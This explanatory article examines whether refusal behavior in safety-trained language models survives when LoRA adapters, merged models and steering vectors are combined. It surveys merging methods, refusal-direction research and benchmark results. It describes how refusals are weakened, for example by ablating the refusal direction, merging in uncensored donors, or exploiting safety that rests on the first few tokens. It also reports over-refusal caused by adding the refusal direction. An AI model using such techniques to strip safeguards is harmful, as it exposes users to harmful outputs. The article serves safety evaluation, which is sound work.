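# Does safety behavior survive when adapters, merged models and steering vectors are combined?

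## How adapters, merged weights and steering vectors change a model

Large language models usually go through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as their developers intend. Companies that deploy these models often want to adapt them to more specific uses, and three techniques let them do so without retraining the whole model. An adapter is a small trained update added to the model's weights. Merging combines the weights of separately trained models by arithmetic. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Developers use these techniques together, and the safety training may not still work when they do.

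Suppose a company building an assistant for clinics downloads a safety-trained model, loads one adapter trained on medical text and another that makes the model answer in a fixed report format, and adds a steering vector for a warmer tone. The model passed a safety test with each addition separately, but doctors will use it with all three at once. Nobody has tested that configuration (the exact combination of base model, adapters, vectors, strengths, order and merging method that runs), and parts that are safe alone can fail together.

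One practical reason to combine interventions is to avoid a separate training run for each set of behaviors. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) point out that N behaviors can combine in 2ᴺ ways, so ten behaviors would take 1,024 separate runs. In *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) list mixing several adapters among the field's main lines of work.

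### Weights, activations and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. These changing lists are called activations. They differ from prompt to prompt and are discarded when the model stops.

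The weights are the numbers that the layers compute with. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Adapters and merging change the weights, while steering changes only the activations. In either case, a change in one layer alters the input to every later layer.

### Adapters and stacking

The usual kind of adapter comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train an update ΔW beside it, which they write as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number. For an input x the layer then computes

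h = W₀x + BAx

instead of W₀x alone. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

In GPT-3, where d is 12,288, a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while the two thin matrices at rank 4 hold about 98,000. Hu and colleagues' update took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A deployer can add the update to the weights and store W₀ + BA, or keep it separate and swap it for another while the model is in service.

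Stacking means loading two or more adapters on one model at the same time. Their updates add, so the stacked weights are

W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … = W + Σ λᵢΔWᵢ

where the mixing weight λᵢ multiplies each update before the addition. (LoRA has a scaling constant of its own, which one can count as part of λ.) Averaging uses the same formula with one restriction, that the mixing weights sum to one. This matters for testing. With two adapters, stacking at λ = 1 moves the weights exactly twice as far from the safety-trained model as averaging at λ = ½ does, in the same direction. A safety test on the averaged model does not cover the stacked one.

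The formula multiplies each adapter's thin matrices before adding the results, because adding the matrices first would give (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that were never trained.

The adapters' weight changes add exactly, but their effects on behavior do not, because layers are nonlinear and, in all but the earliest layers, the formatting adapter receives activations that the medical adapter has already altered. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, warn that such additions can produce behavior that simple linear reasoning does not predict.

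### Merging

Merging applies the same arithmetic to whole models. Its basic object is the task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task vectors. An adapter's task vector is its ΔW. What a task vector contains depends on which model counts as the base. The clinic company's base is the safety-trained model, so its two task vectors contain only medical and formatting changes. Merging studies often start from the raw pretrained model instead, so a chat model's task vector also contains its safety training, mixed with everything else the model learned after pretraining.

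Models need a common base to merge well. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay close together and their internal units keep the same roles. Models trained from scratch arrange their units in unrelated orders, and averaging them usually ruins both. Song and Zheng also state that the loss of a half-and-half average exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss curves. Nearby models therefore merge with little added loss, but this applies only to the loss being measured, so a small increase in loss on medical questions does not show whether refusals changed.

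The table uses five weights to show how the methods differ. The first two rows are invented task vectors, and the other rows give the change each method makes to the base weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical task vector | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Formatting task vector | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear averaging | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
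| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| TIES, keeping 3 of 5, λ = 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| DARE (p = ½, one draw), then task arithmetic, λ = 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

**Linear averaging** takes the mean of each weight across the models. The two models differ on weight 1, and averaging leaves a small value of 0.2. Only the formatting model changed weight 4, and averaging halves that change.

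**Task arithmetic** adds the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a mixing weight λ, and adds the result to the base model, giving θ(base) + λ Σ τᵢ. In this example, λ = ½ would give the same result as averaging. At λ = 1, weight 2, which both models moved in the same direction, moves further than it did in either model.

**TIES** (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) handles disagreement between task vectors in three steps called trim, elect and merge. Trimming keeps the largest values by magnitude in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. With three of five kept, the medical vector becomes (0.6, −0.4, 0, 0, 0.5) and the formatting vector becomes (−0.2, −0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). Electing picks the sign with the larger total magnitude at each position. On weight 1, 0.6 outweighs −0.2, so the sign is positive. Merging averages only the nonzero values with the chosen sign, so weight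 1 gets the medical model's full 0.6 and the formatting model's −0.2 is dropped. The default recipe keeps only the top 20% of values.

**DARE** (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*) prepares task vectors for another merging method. It sets each value to 0 with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so the expected value of each stays the same. Suppose p = ½, and chance removes values 1 and 3 of the medical vector and values 2 and 5 of the formatting vector. The remaining values double, giving (0, −0.8, 0, 0, 1.0) and (−0.4, 0, 0, 1.6, 0), and task arithmetic adds the two vectors. The result lowers weight 1, which every other method raised. In a real layer, each output sums over thousands of weights, and most of these errors cancel. Still, a new random draw gives a slightly different model, so a careful record of a configuration would include the random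 seed.

**SLERP** (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc between two models' weight vectors instead of a straight line, which keeps the merged vector from shrinking.

TIES and DARE both rely on task vectors being highly redundant. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping the top 20% of values preserved performance across eleven tasks, and Yu and colleagues could delete 90% and sometimes 99% of values with little loss. Merging still lowers performance. On the language model T5-large, separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8 on their tasks, while merging them without any tuning of the merge gave 59.6 with linear averaging, 73.5 with task arithmetic and 74.4 with TIES. All these results are for skills such as language understanding, mathematics and code. Values that are redundant for solving arithmetic problems may well be needed for declining harmful requests.

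### Steering vectors

Building a steering vector takes no training, only a set of contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of prompts that differ in a single token. One prompt is a multiple-choice question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behavior; the other is the same question followed by the letter of the opposite answer. They ran the model on both, recorded the activations at that letter in one layer, and averaged the differences over all pairs:

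v = mean of [h(with the behavior) − h(without it)]

What the two prompts share cancels out, leaving mostly the behavior. The vector was applied by replacing the activation h with h + αv at every token after the user's prompt. The steering strength α sets the size of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained model, a refusal steering vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86 at strength α = 1 and lowered it to 0.56 at α = −1. Panickssery and colleagues kept to a narrow range of strengths because larger ones made the text worse. They also applied steering vectors to fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. For three of seven behaviors, adding the vector pushed the model further in both directions than fine-tuning alone. But steering the fine-tuned model toward refusal unexpectedly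 lowered its refusal score.

Steering strengths do not carry over from one model to another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) scaled their vectors to length one and used a strength (α) of 100 on Gemma 2 9B but 2.5 on Llama 3 8B. A vendor's advice to "use strength 2" means little unless it also specifies the model, the layer and the length of the vector.

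### What safety training leaves in a model

The most visible result of safety training is refusal, and refusals tend to open with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two safety-trained models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma 7B with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

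They then compared each model with its base version, which had no safety training, at each token of harmful answers. They used KL divergence, which increases as two probability distributions become more different. The two versions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. In a second experiment, the Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". In these models, a good part of the effect of safety training is therefore to get the first few words right.

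Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, and a model that already opens with a refusal seldom produces the harmful text that would lower its reward. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to the way models generate text, in which each new token continues consistently from the ones before it.

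Adapters and merging could undo a refusal by slightly shifting the probabilities of a few early tokens, while the model otherwise looks normal. Qi and colleagues found that when fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens refusals, the first tokens change most. Their result covers a single change to a safety-trained model, not several combined.

Training can make safety behavior less dependent on early tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes this dependence as typical of current models, but reports a training design that spreads the safety effect over a longer stretch of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference training with the standard form in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged form suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly.

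The effects of safety training can also be found in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones, the same way a steering vector is built. They did this at different layers and token positions, then picked the direction that controlled refusal best. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing that direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

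The refusal direction is the direction in activation space that best separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. To find it, Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by harmfulness. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, which fits the definition more closely because models refuse some harmless prompts and answer some harmful ones.

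Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging and found several independent ones. They also found cones, in which every mixture of a few basic directions with non-negative weights controls refusal. They showed that intervening on one direction can still affect another at right angles to it, so adding steering vectors that are at right angles doesn't guarantee that their effects stay separate.

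Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect, as the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

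Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work by Zhao and colleagues that found a separate direction for each, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

The single direction is still useful for checking steering vectors, because a vector that points against it is a warning sign. However, a vector with no component along it may still act on one of the other directions.

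### Measuring safety

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines. Both are needed because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, compute both with a second language model as judge, which labels each answer safe, harmful or incomprehensible. The last label is useful for testing combinations because a bad merge or an overly strong vector can leave a model producing gibberish, which lowers the attack success rate without making the model any better at refusing. Arditi and colleagues used a simpler method, counting refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This does not show whether an answer is coherent or harmful,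 so they added a separate classifier for harmful content.

Terminology also varies between papers. Qi and colleagues use "attack success rate" only for tests with adversarial prompts and call the rate on plain requests the "harmfulness rate". A model with a 2% rate on plain requests is very different from one with a 2% rate under attack.

A static safety test uses a fixed set of harmful prompts, while an adaptive test lets the tester revise prompts in response to the model. Li and colleagues ran a static test with a public benchmark and a few fixed templates. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, which makes them suitable for comparing many configurations, but they show only how a model handles the prompts on the list. An adaptive tester can follow up on a hesitant or partial refusal, and so has a better chance of finding a weakness that appears only in the combined model.

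## Why parts that are safe alone can fail together

The clinic company's medical adapter and its warm-tone vector can each pass a safety test alone but fail one when combined, even if they do not conflict. Each may reduce the same safety margin, and that margin may be large enough to absorb either reduction but not both.

### A threshold model of refusal

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, suggest a simple picture of refusal that makes this idea precise. They found that a linear classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy using only the activations of safety-trained models. A model could therefore compute a score ⟨w, h⟩ and refuse when it exceeds a threshold. Here h is the activation, w is a direction that tracks harmfulness, and ⟨w, h⟩ is their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A harmful prompt's safety margin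 is the distance between its score and the threshold.

Adding a steering vector v at strength α shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, from ⟨w, h⟩ to ⟨w, h⟩ + α⟨w, v⟩. If a developer adds several vectors at one layer, their shifts add up. An adapter that adds ΔW to the weights of a layer with input x shifts the score by ⟨w, ΔWx⟩, which depends on the prompt.

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose that margins across harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and that the model answers harmfully whenever the margin is below zero. Part A lowers every margin by 1.6 and part B by 1.8.

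| Configuration | Mean margin | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| A alone | 1.4 | 8.1% |
| B alone | 1.2 | 11.5% |
| A and B at full strength | −0.4 | 65.5% |
| A and B at half weight each | 1.3 | 9.7% |

Adding the separate effects predicts a failure rate of 8.1 + 11.5 − 0.1 = 19.5% for the full combination, less than a third of the actual 65.5%. The shifts added exactly, to 3.4, but the failure rates did not because few prompts start near the threshold. Either part alone pushes only the tail of the distribution across it, while the two together push the middle across. A company that tested the half-weight average and then deployed the full-strength stack would expect a failure rate of 9.7% and get 65.5%.

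The interaction is the part of the combined effect that is left after adding up the separate effects. If F is the failure rate, it equals

F(A,B) − F(A) − F(B) + F(none)

The last term adds the starting rate back once because subtracting both single-part rates removes it twice. In the example, the interaction is 65.5 − 8.1 − 11.5 + 0.1 = 46 percentage points.

The size and even the sign of the interaction depend on how close the model already is to the threshold. If each part lowered the margins by only 0.5, the failure rate would be 0.6% with either part alone and 2.3% with both, an interaction of about 1 point. If each lowered them by 4, the rates would be 84% and nearly 100%, an interaction of −68 points. The interaction is negative in that case because either part alone leaves few prompts that could still fail, not because the parts protect against each other.

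Researchers therefore have to choose a scale for measuring interactions. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) tests pairs of task vectors at 49 combinations of mixing weights and divides the interaction by how far the model moved from its base. This makes pairs with large and small overall effects easier to compare. The paper presents its measure as one choice among several possible definitions of additivity.

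Some evidence suggests that real models behave in this threshold-like way, though it comes from studying one change at a time. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the probability of a steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α grows. The paper also reports experiments that steered real models toward traits such as joy and evil, sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength. Most of the resulting curves were S-shaped, but the experiments did not measure refusals.

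For weight changes, the threshold may be even sharper. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a "safety basin", a region around a safety-trained model's weights where the attack success rate stays low, with safety collapsing almost as a step function at the edge. Two updates that each stay inside the basin could cross the edge when combined. The distance to the edge also depends on direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that models stay safe under much larger weight changes along the line between the unaligned and aligned models than along harmful directions perpendicular to it.

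### Cross terms between layers

In the threshold model, a developer who measured each part's shift could predict the combined failure rate. Stacked adapters also have effects that no test of a single adapter can reveal. Take two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, and ignore any nonlinearity between them. Adapter A changes the layers by A₁ and A₂, and adapter B changes them by B₁ and B₂. (These are the adapters' full updates, not their thin matrices.) The stacked model computes

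(W₂ + A₂ + B₂)(W₁ + A₁ + B₁)

Multiplying this out gives nine terms. W₂W₁ is the original model. A₂W₁, W₂A₁ and A₂A₁ occur in the model with A alone, and the corresponding three terms occur with B alone. The remaining two, A₂B₁ and B₂A₁, occur in neither single-adapter model. In A₂B₁, adapter A's update to the second layer acts on the output of adapter B's update to the first layer. Neither adapter's training included such inputs.

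Combining an adapter with a steering vector produces a term that neither produces alone. If a developer adds a steering vector αv to the input h of a layer whose weights W the adapter has changed by A, the layer computes (W + A)(h + αv), which includes αAv. Testing the vector on the unadapted model misses this term, and so does testing the adapter without the vector.

These terms between layers remain even when the developer adds the adapters' full updates. Adding the adapters' thin matrices before multiplying them is a shortcut that creates separate terms, and *LoRI* (2025) describes the resulting interference as small but not negligible.

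According to *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026), the error from interactions between layers scales with the product of the layers' update sizes. Halving both adapters therefore halves their direct effects but cuts that error to about a quarter. The paper also finds that merging only some of the layers improves performance.

How much the cross terms matter in practice is less clear. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) shows that merging early layers gives later layers different inputs from those used to plan the merge, and that this mismatch was worse in a larger vision model. By contrast, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites earlier work in which a merged model's activations were close to a linear mix of its parents' activations, which makes large cross terms unlikely. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026)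 derives an upper limit on the harm from merging by summing the errors of each layer, so keeping those errors small helps.

All of this is about task performance, and refusals could be more sensitive. Suppose, in the invented example, that neither adapter alone moves the margins but their cross terms lower them by 2. The model would then fail on 0.1% of harmful prompts with either adapter alone and on 15.9% with both. Even a developer who had measured each adapter's shift precisely would have predicted no change.

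### Updates of unequal size

The sum of two updates of very different lengths points in almost the same direction as the longer one. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, work this out for two task vectors at right angles. If the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, the sum's cosine similarity is 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer vector and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter. When the shorter vector is one-sixth as long, these are 0.99 and 0.16.

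Gaps of this size can arise from ordinary training choices. When Yoshida and colleagues trained vision models at ten times the learning rate, the task vectors became five to seven times longer. They then merged models for eight vision tasks, one of them trained at the higher rate. Average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES.

However, a plain sum still contains the shorter update at full size, even though that update contributes little to the sum's direction. Its effect is weakened when a developer lowers λ for the whole sum to limit the longer update, or when a method such as TIES resolves conflicts between the updates by magnitude. Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking the longer vector before merging instead of stretching the shorter one.

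The same problem occurs in language models. In *Decouple before Integration* (2026), the task vector from supervised fine-tuning had a length of 15 to 20 in most layers. The vector from reinforcement learning was far shorter, although it carried important reasoning ability. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) attributes the poor results of standard merging methods on adapters mainly to differences in size. Steering vectors also vary in length, and *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found some that were 2.8 times as long as others in the same layer.

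Refusals depend on an update's shift along w, so its length can overstate or understate its effect on safety. A long update nearly at right angles to w may barely change refusals, while a short one that points against w can use up most of the margin.

### What orthogonality guarantees

Developers sometimes take orthogonality, meaning that two updates are at right angles, as a sign that they can combine the updates safely. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that two updates within a single layer do not interfere if the directions they read from are orthogonal and the directions they write to are also orthogonal. If the directions coincide, the updates double or cancel. At angles in between, the interference is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

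But this describes only how the updates relate to each other, not to refusal. Suppose activations have two numbers and w = (1, 1). Part A adds (−1.6, 0) and part B adds (0, −1.8). These additions are orthogonal, yet they lower the score by 1.6 and 1.8, the same shifts that produced a 65.5% failure rate in the table.

Two adapters can still interfere with each other's tasks when the cosine between their weight changes is zero. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) points out that an adapter leaves another task unaffected only if it maps all of that task's activations to zero. In the language model RoBERTa-large, a task's activations typically span all the available directions, so an adapter generally cannot meet this condition, and the paper's method only reduces the overlap. Orthogonality within each layer also does not remove cross terms between layers, because A₂B₁ depends on how one layer's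 output directions line up with the next layer's input directions.

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested orthogonality in an image generator. They trained adapters for 30 concepts, merged them in pairs, and made their outputs orthogonal by randomly deleting values so that at most one adapter contributed to each output position. Five people compared the images, and a majority preferred the plain sum in 81.3% of cases. Much of that gap probably comes from the random deletion, which lowered image quality. The orthogonal version won only 52.7% of the time against a merge with the same amount of deletion but no orthogonality, so orthogonality contributed very little.

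For language models, *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the angle between adapters only weakly predicted how well they combined. This is weak evidence because the merged models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the questions correctly, and with scores that low, even a strong effect of the angle would be hard to see.

### Skills that do not compose

A combination can also fail because it lacks a skill that its parts were expected to produce together. The clinic company might hope that an adapter trained on medicine and another trained to decline dangerous requests would together decline dangerous medical requests. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that combining adapters rarely produces such a new skill, though they tested factual reasoning and mathematics, not refusals. They call on researchers to stop inventing ways to recycle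 adapters until they understand when recycling works.

Chen and colleagues analyze theoretically a one-layer model with two adapters that each change one fact. One adapter makes the model answer that X's spouse is Y, and the other that Y lives in Z. They show that each adapter works like an entry in a lookup table, responding to the encoding of its own training prompt and replacing the old answer with the new one. The question "Where does X's spouse live?" partly resembles both training prompts, so both adapters respond in part, and the summed model produces a mixture of Y and Z. The two updates don't interfere with each other, but answering the question requires passing Y from the first lookup to the second, and adding the updates doesn't do that.

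A model with many layers might pass the intermediate answer along, so Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on six models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used made-up relationships to train one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where those people lived. They combined the adapters by averaging them or by using Arrow, which weights each adapter by how well it matches the current input, but did not test a plain sum at full strength. Accuracy on the two-step questions stayed below 10% in every model.

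When both adapters' training data also included worked two-step examples about other people, Arrow's accuracy on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 7.8% to 94.1%. Averaging reached only 10.8%. Two-step examples without the written-out reasoning did not help, leaving Arrow at 3.9%. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a weighted sum reached 21% after the researchers fitted its weights on half of the target questions.

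Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model specialized for mathematics, solved 68% of a set of hard problems unmodified and 34% after researchers averaged in two adapters trained on easier versions of the problems. They compared this result with the unmodified model but not with each adapter alone, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from an interaction between the adapters.

If refusals behave like these skills, a model that answers medical questions well and refuses general dangerous requests may still answer dangerous medical ones. The company would need to test the model on those requests specifically.

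### When the threshold model misleads

The threshold model assumes a single score, and the evidence for that is mixed. The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues studied behaved almost like one under steering. But Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, so a part might leave one direction alone and weaken another. Harmfulness and refusal also have separate directions. *Minionese* notes that researchers extracted the first at the instruction itself and the second just after it. One vector could weaken the recognition of harm while another weakened the refusal that normally follows, and a developer who checked only one direction would miss the effect on the other.

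Nonlinear layers make the threshold model less reliable at high steering strengths. The shift α⟨w, v⟩ is exact only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers rescale the activations, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as α becomes very large, the output depends only on the vector, not the prompt. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the steered trait grew stronger up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. Two vectors that are each within the useful range can exceed it when combined, and the output may then be gibberish instead of the harmful answers that the threshold model predicts.

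Shifts can also cancel each other out. If A lowers the margins by 1.6 and B raises them by 1.6, the combination fails on only 0.1% of prompts and passes its test. If the company later removes B, the failure rate rises to 8.1%.

An adapter's average shift can hide large differences between prompts. If A lowers the margins only for requests about drugs and B only for requests about weapons, no prompt loses margin twice. The interaction is then zero, but a calculation from average shifts would give a positive one. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* therefore computes the interaction for each prompt and checks whether it differs between groups of prompts before averaging.

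## What happens to refusals when new skills are merged in

The clinic company could merge a published medical model into its chat model instead of training its own medical adapter. The medical model may have had no safety training, or may have lost its effects. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe were the first safety tests of merged models. One of their merges, similar to the company's, combined a safety-trained chat model (Llama 3 8B Instruct) with a biomedical model of the same size (OpenBioLLM).

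### Merging with a less safe specialist

Hammoud and colleagues gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection, and a classifier labeled the answers safe or unsafe. They report the share of safe answers, but the table shows the unsafe share, so lower is safer. The ranges cover several merging methods and ways of choosing the mixing weights, none of which used safety data.

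| Models merged | Unsafe answers, each parent | Unsafe answers, merged models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, OpenBioLLM | 2.1%, 51.7% | 7.4% to 20.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, MAmmoTH2 (science and mathematics) | 8.5%, 35.2% | 24.9% to 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, WizardMath, MAmmoTH2 | 8.4%, 20.0%, 35.0% | 23.5% to 51.7% |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", slightly overstates the results for the biomedical pair. All seven merges of that pair were closer to the safe parent than to the unsafe one, although the worst still gave almost ten times as many unsafe answers as Llama. The subtitle fits the three-model merges better. Two of them gave unsafe answers about 51% of the time, compared with 35% for their least safe parent.

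Those two merges got their mixing weights from an automatic search that scored candidates on questions from the specialists' own fields. When Hammoud and colleagues added harmful questions paired with refusals to the search data, the unsafe share of the three-model TIES merge fell from 50.9% to 23.4%, and its accuracy rose slightly. For the biomedical TIES merge, it fell from 20.2% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy. Safer mixing weights were therefore available without losing accuracy, but a search scored only on skill does not select for them. Even with this fix, the best merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH2 gave 21.7% unsafe answers, compared with 8.5% for Mistral alone.

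These experiments can't show whether a new skill harms refusals by itself. Hammoud and colleagues used the chat model as the base, so a specialist's task vector is the full difference between the specialist and the chat model, including any safety training the specialist lacks. Adding that vector brings in the skill and removes some of the safety training at the same time.

A merge can also be less safe than both models in a pair. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, used HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct had an attack success rate of 54.75% and the mathematics model MetaMath 46%, while three ways of merging them gave 55.75% to 63.75%. When they merged WizardLM 13B (28.25%) with a code model (15.5%), the same three methods all gave about 37%. A company that tested only the parents would have had no warning. (Rates from different test sets are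 not comparable. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave 2.1% unsafe answers on BeaverTails but had an attack success rate of 21.5% on HarmBench.)

Some merges produced models that did not work. The WizardLM pair, merged with a fourth method, could not follow ordinary instructions. Ma, Liu and colleagues left its safety score blank because a model that answers nothing would appear perfectly safe. Another merged model repeated phrases such as "the answer is 42" whatever the question.

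The paper's own merging method, which keeps the weights important for safety apart from those important for other skills, cut the attack success rate of the Mistral merge to 16%. However, the merged model solved 50.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 50.2% for Mistral Instruct and 75.4% for MetaMath, so on this test it gained almost none of the skill the merge was meant to add.

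### A controlled test with one donor

To isolate the effect of a skill, researchers need a donor (the model whose task vector they add) that started from the safety-trained model itself. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark that uses such donors. Each merge adds one donor to one safety-trained model, so it tests a single change.

The study used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as base models. One donor was an adapter trained on harmless mathematics problems, and the other was a public model from which someone had deliberately removed the refusal direction. Merging each base model with each donor, using four methods at five mixing weights, produced 120 merged models.

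Every merged model then received the same 400 HarmBench requests in a static test. An answer counted as harmful only if two classifiers both labeled it unsafe. The researchers also labeled 100 answers by hand, and this rule matched their labels 84% of the time.

The table gives attack success rates for task arithmetic.

| Base and donor | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
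|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen, refusals removed | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama, refusals removed | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Mistral, refusals removed | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

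The donor whose refusals had been deliberately removed raised the attack success rate on all three base models, and raised it more at higher mixing weights. The mathematics donor did not raise the rate on Qwen or Llama, but on Mistral it raised the rate as much as the donor without refusals did.

Ma, Shi and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to its weaker safety training. This is plausible under the threshold model, because unmerged Mistral already answered nearly half of the requests harmfully, and many of the rest were probably so close to the threshold that a small shift could change the response. But Mistral was the only weak base in the grid, and it differs from the other two in many other ways.

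On Qwen and Llama, merging in the mathematics donor cut the measured failure rate by about half or more, but most of this improvement is probably a scoring artifact. Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, and the benchmark's official check counts a failure only if the model reproduces the text nearly word for word. Ma, Shi and colleagues scored these requests with the same two classifiers they used for the others. The classifiers flagged 21% of the copyright answers from the unmerged models and the mathematics merges, while the official check flagged none. Copyright requests made up about a quarter of the 50 requests the researchers examined more closely, so errors at that rate would add around 5 percentage points to a model's score. A merged model that attempts fewer of these texts would therefore look safer even if it didn't refuse anything more dangerous.

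The refusal-removed donor is an extreme case, but a company could use one by accident because labels on public models are unreliable. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5 7B whose publishers describe them as uncensored or stripped of refusals. Before merging, their attack success rates ranged from 21%, about the same as ordinary Qwen, to 68%. One donor, which had lost its refusals through further training rather than removal of the refusal direction, raised the merged model's rate from 20% to 47%. A safety test before merging would have exposed this donor, because its own rate was 63%.

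### When the merging method matters

In the 120-model grid, the four methods never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points for the same base, donor and mixing weight. Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector and not from the merging method. With one donor, this is close to a mathematical necessity. A weighted average of base and donor is the same as task arithmetic:

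(1 − λ)θ(base) + λθ(donor) = θ(base) + λτ

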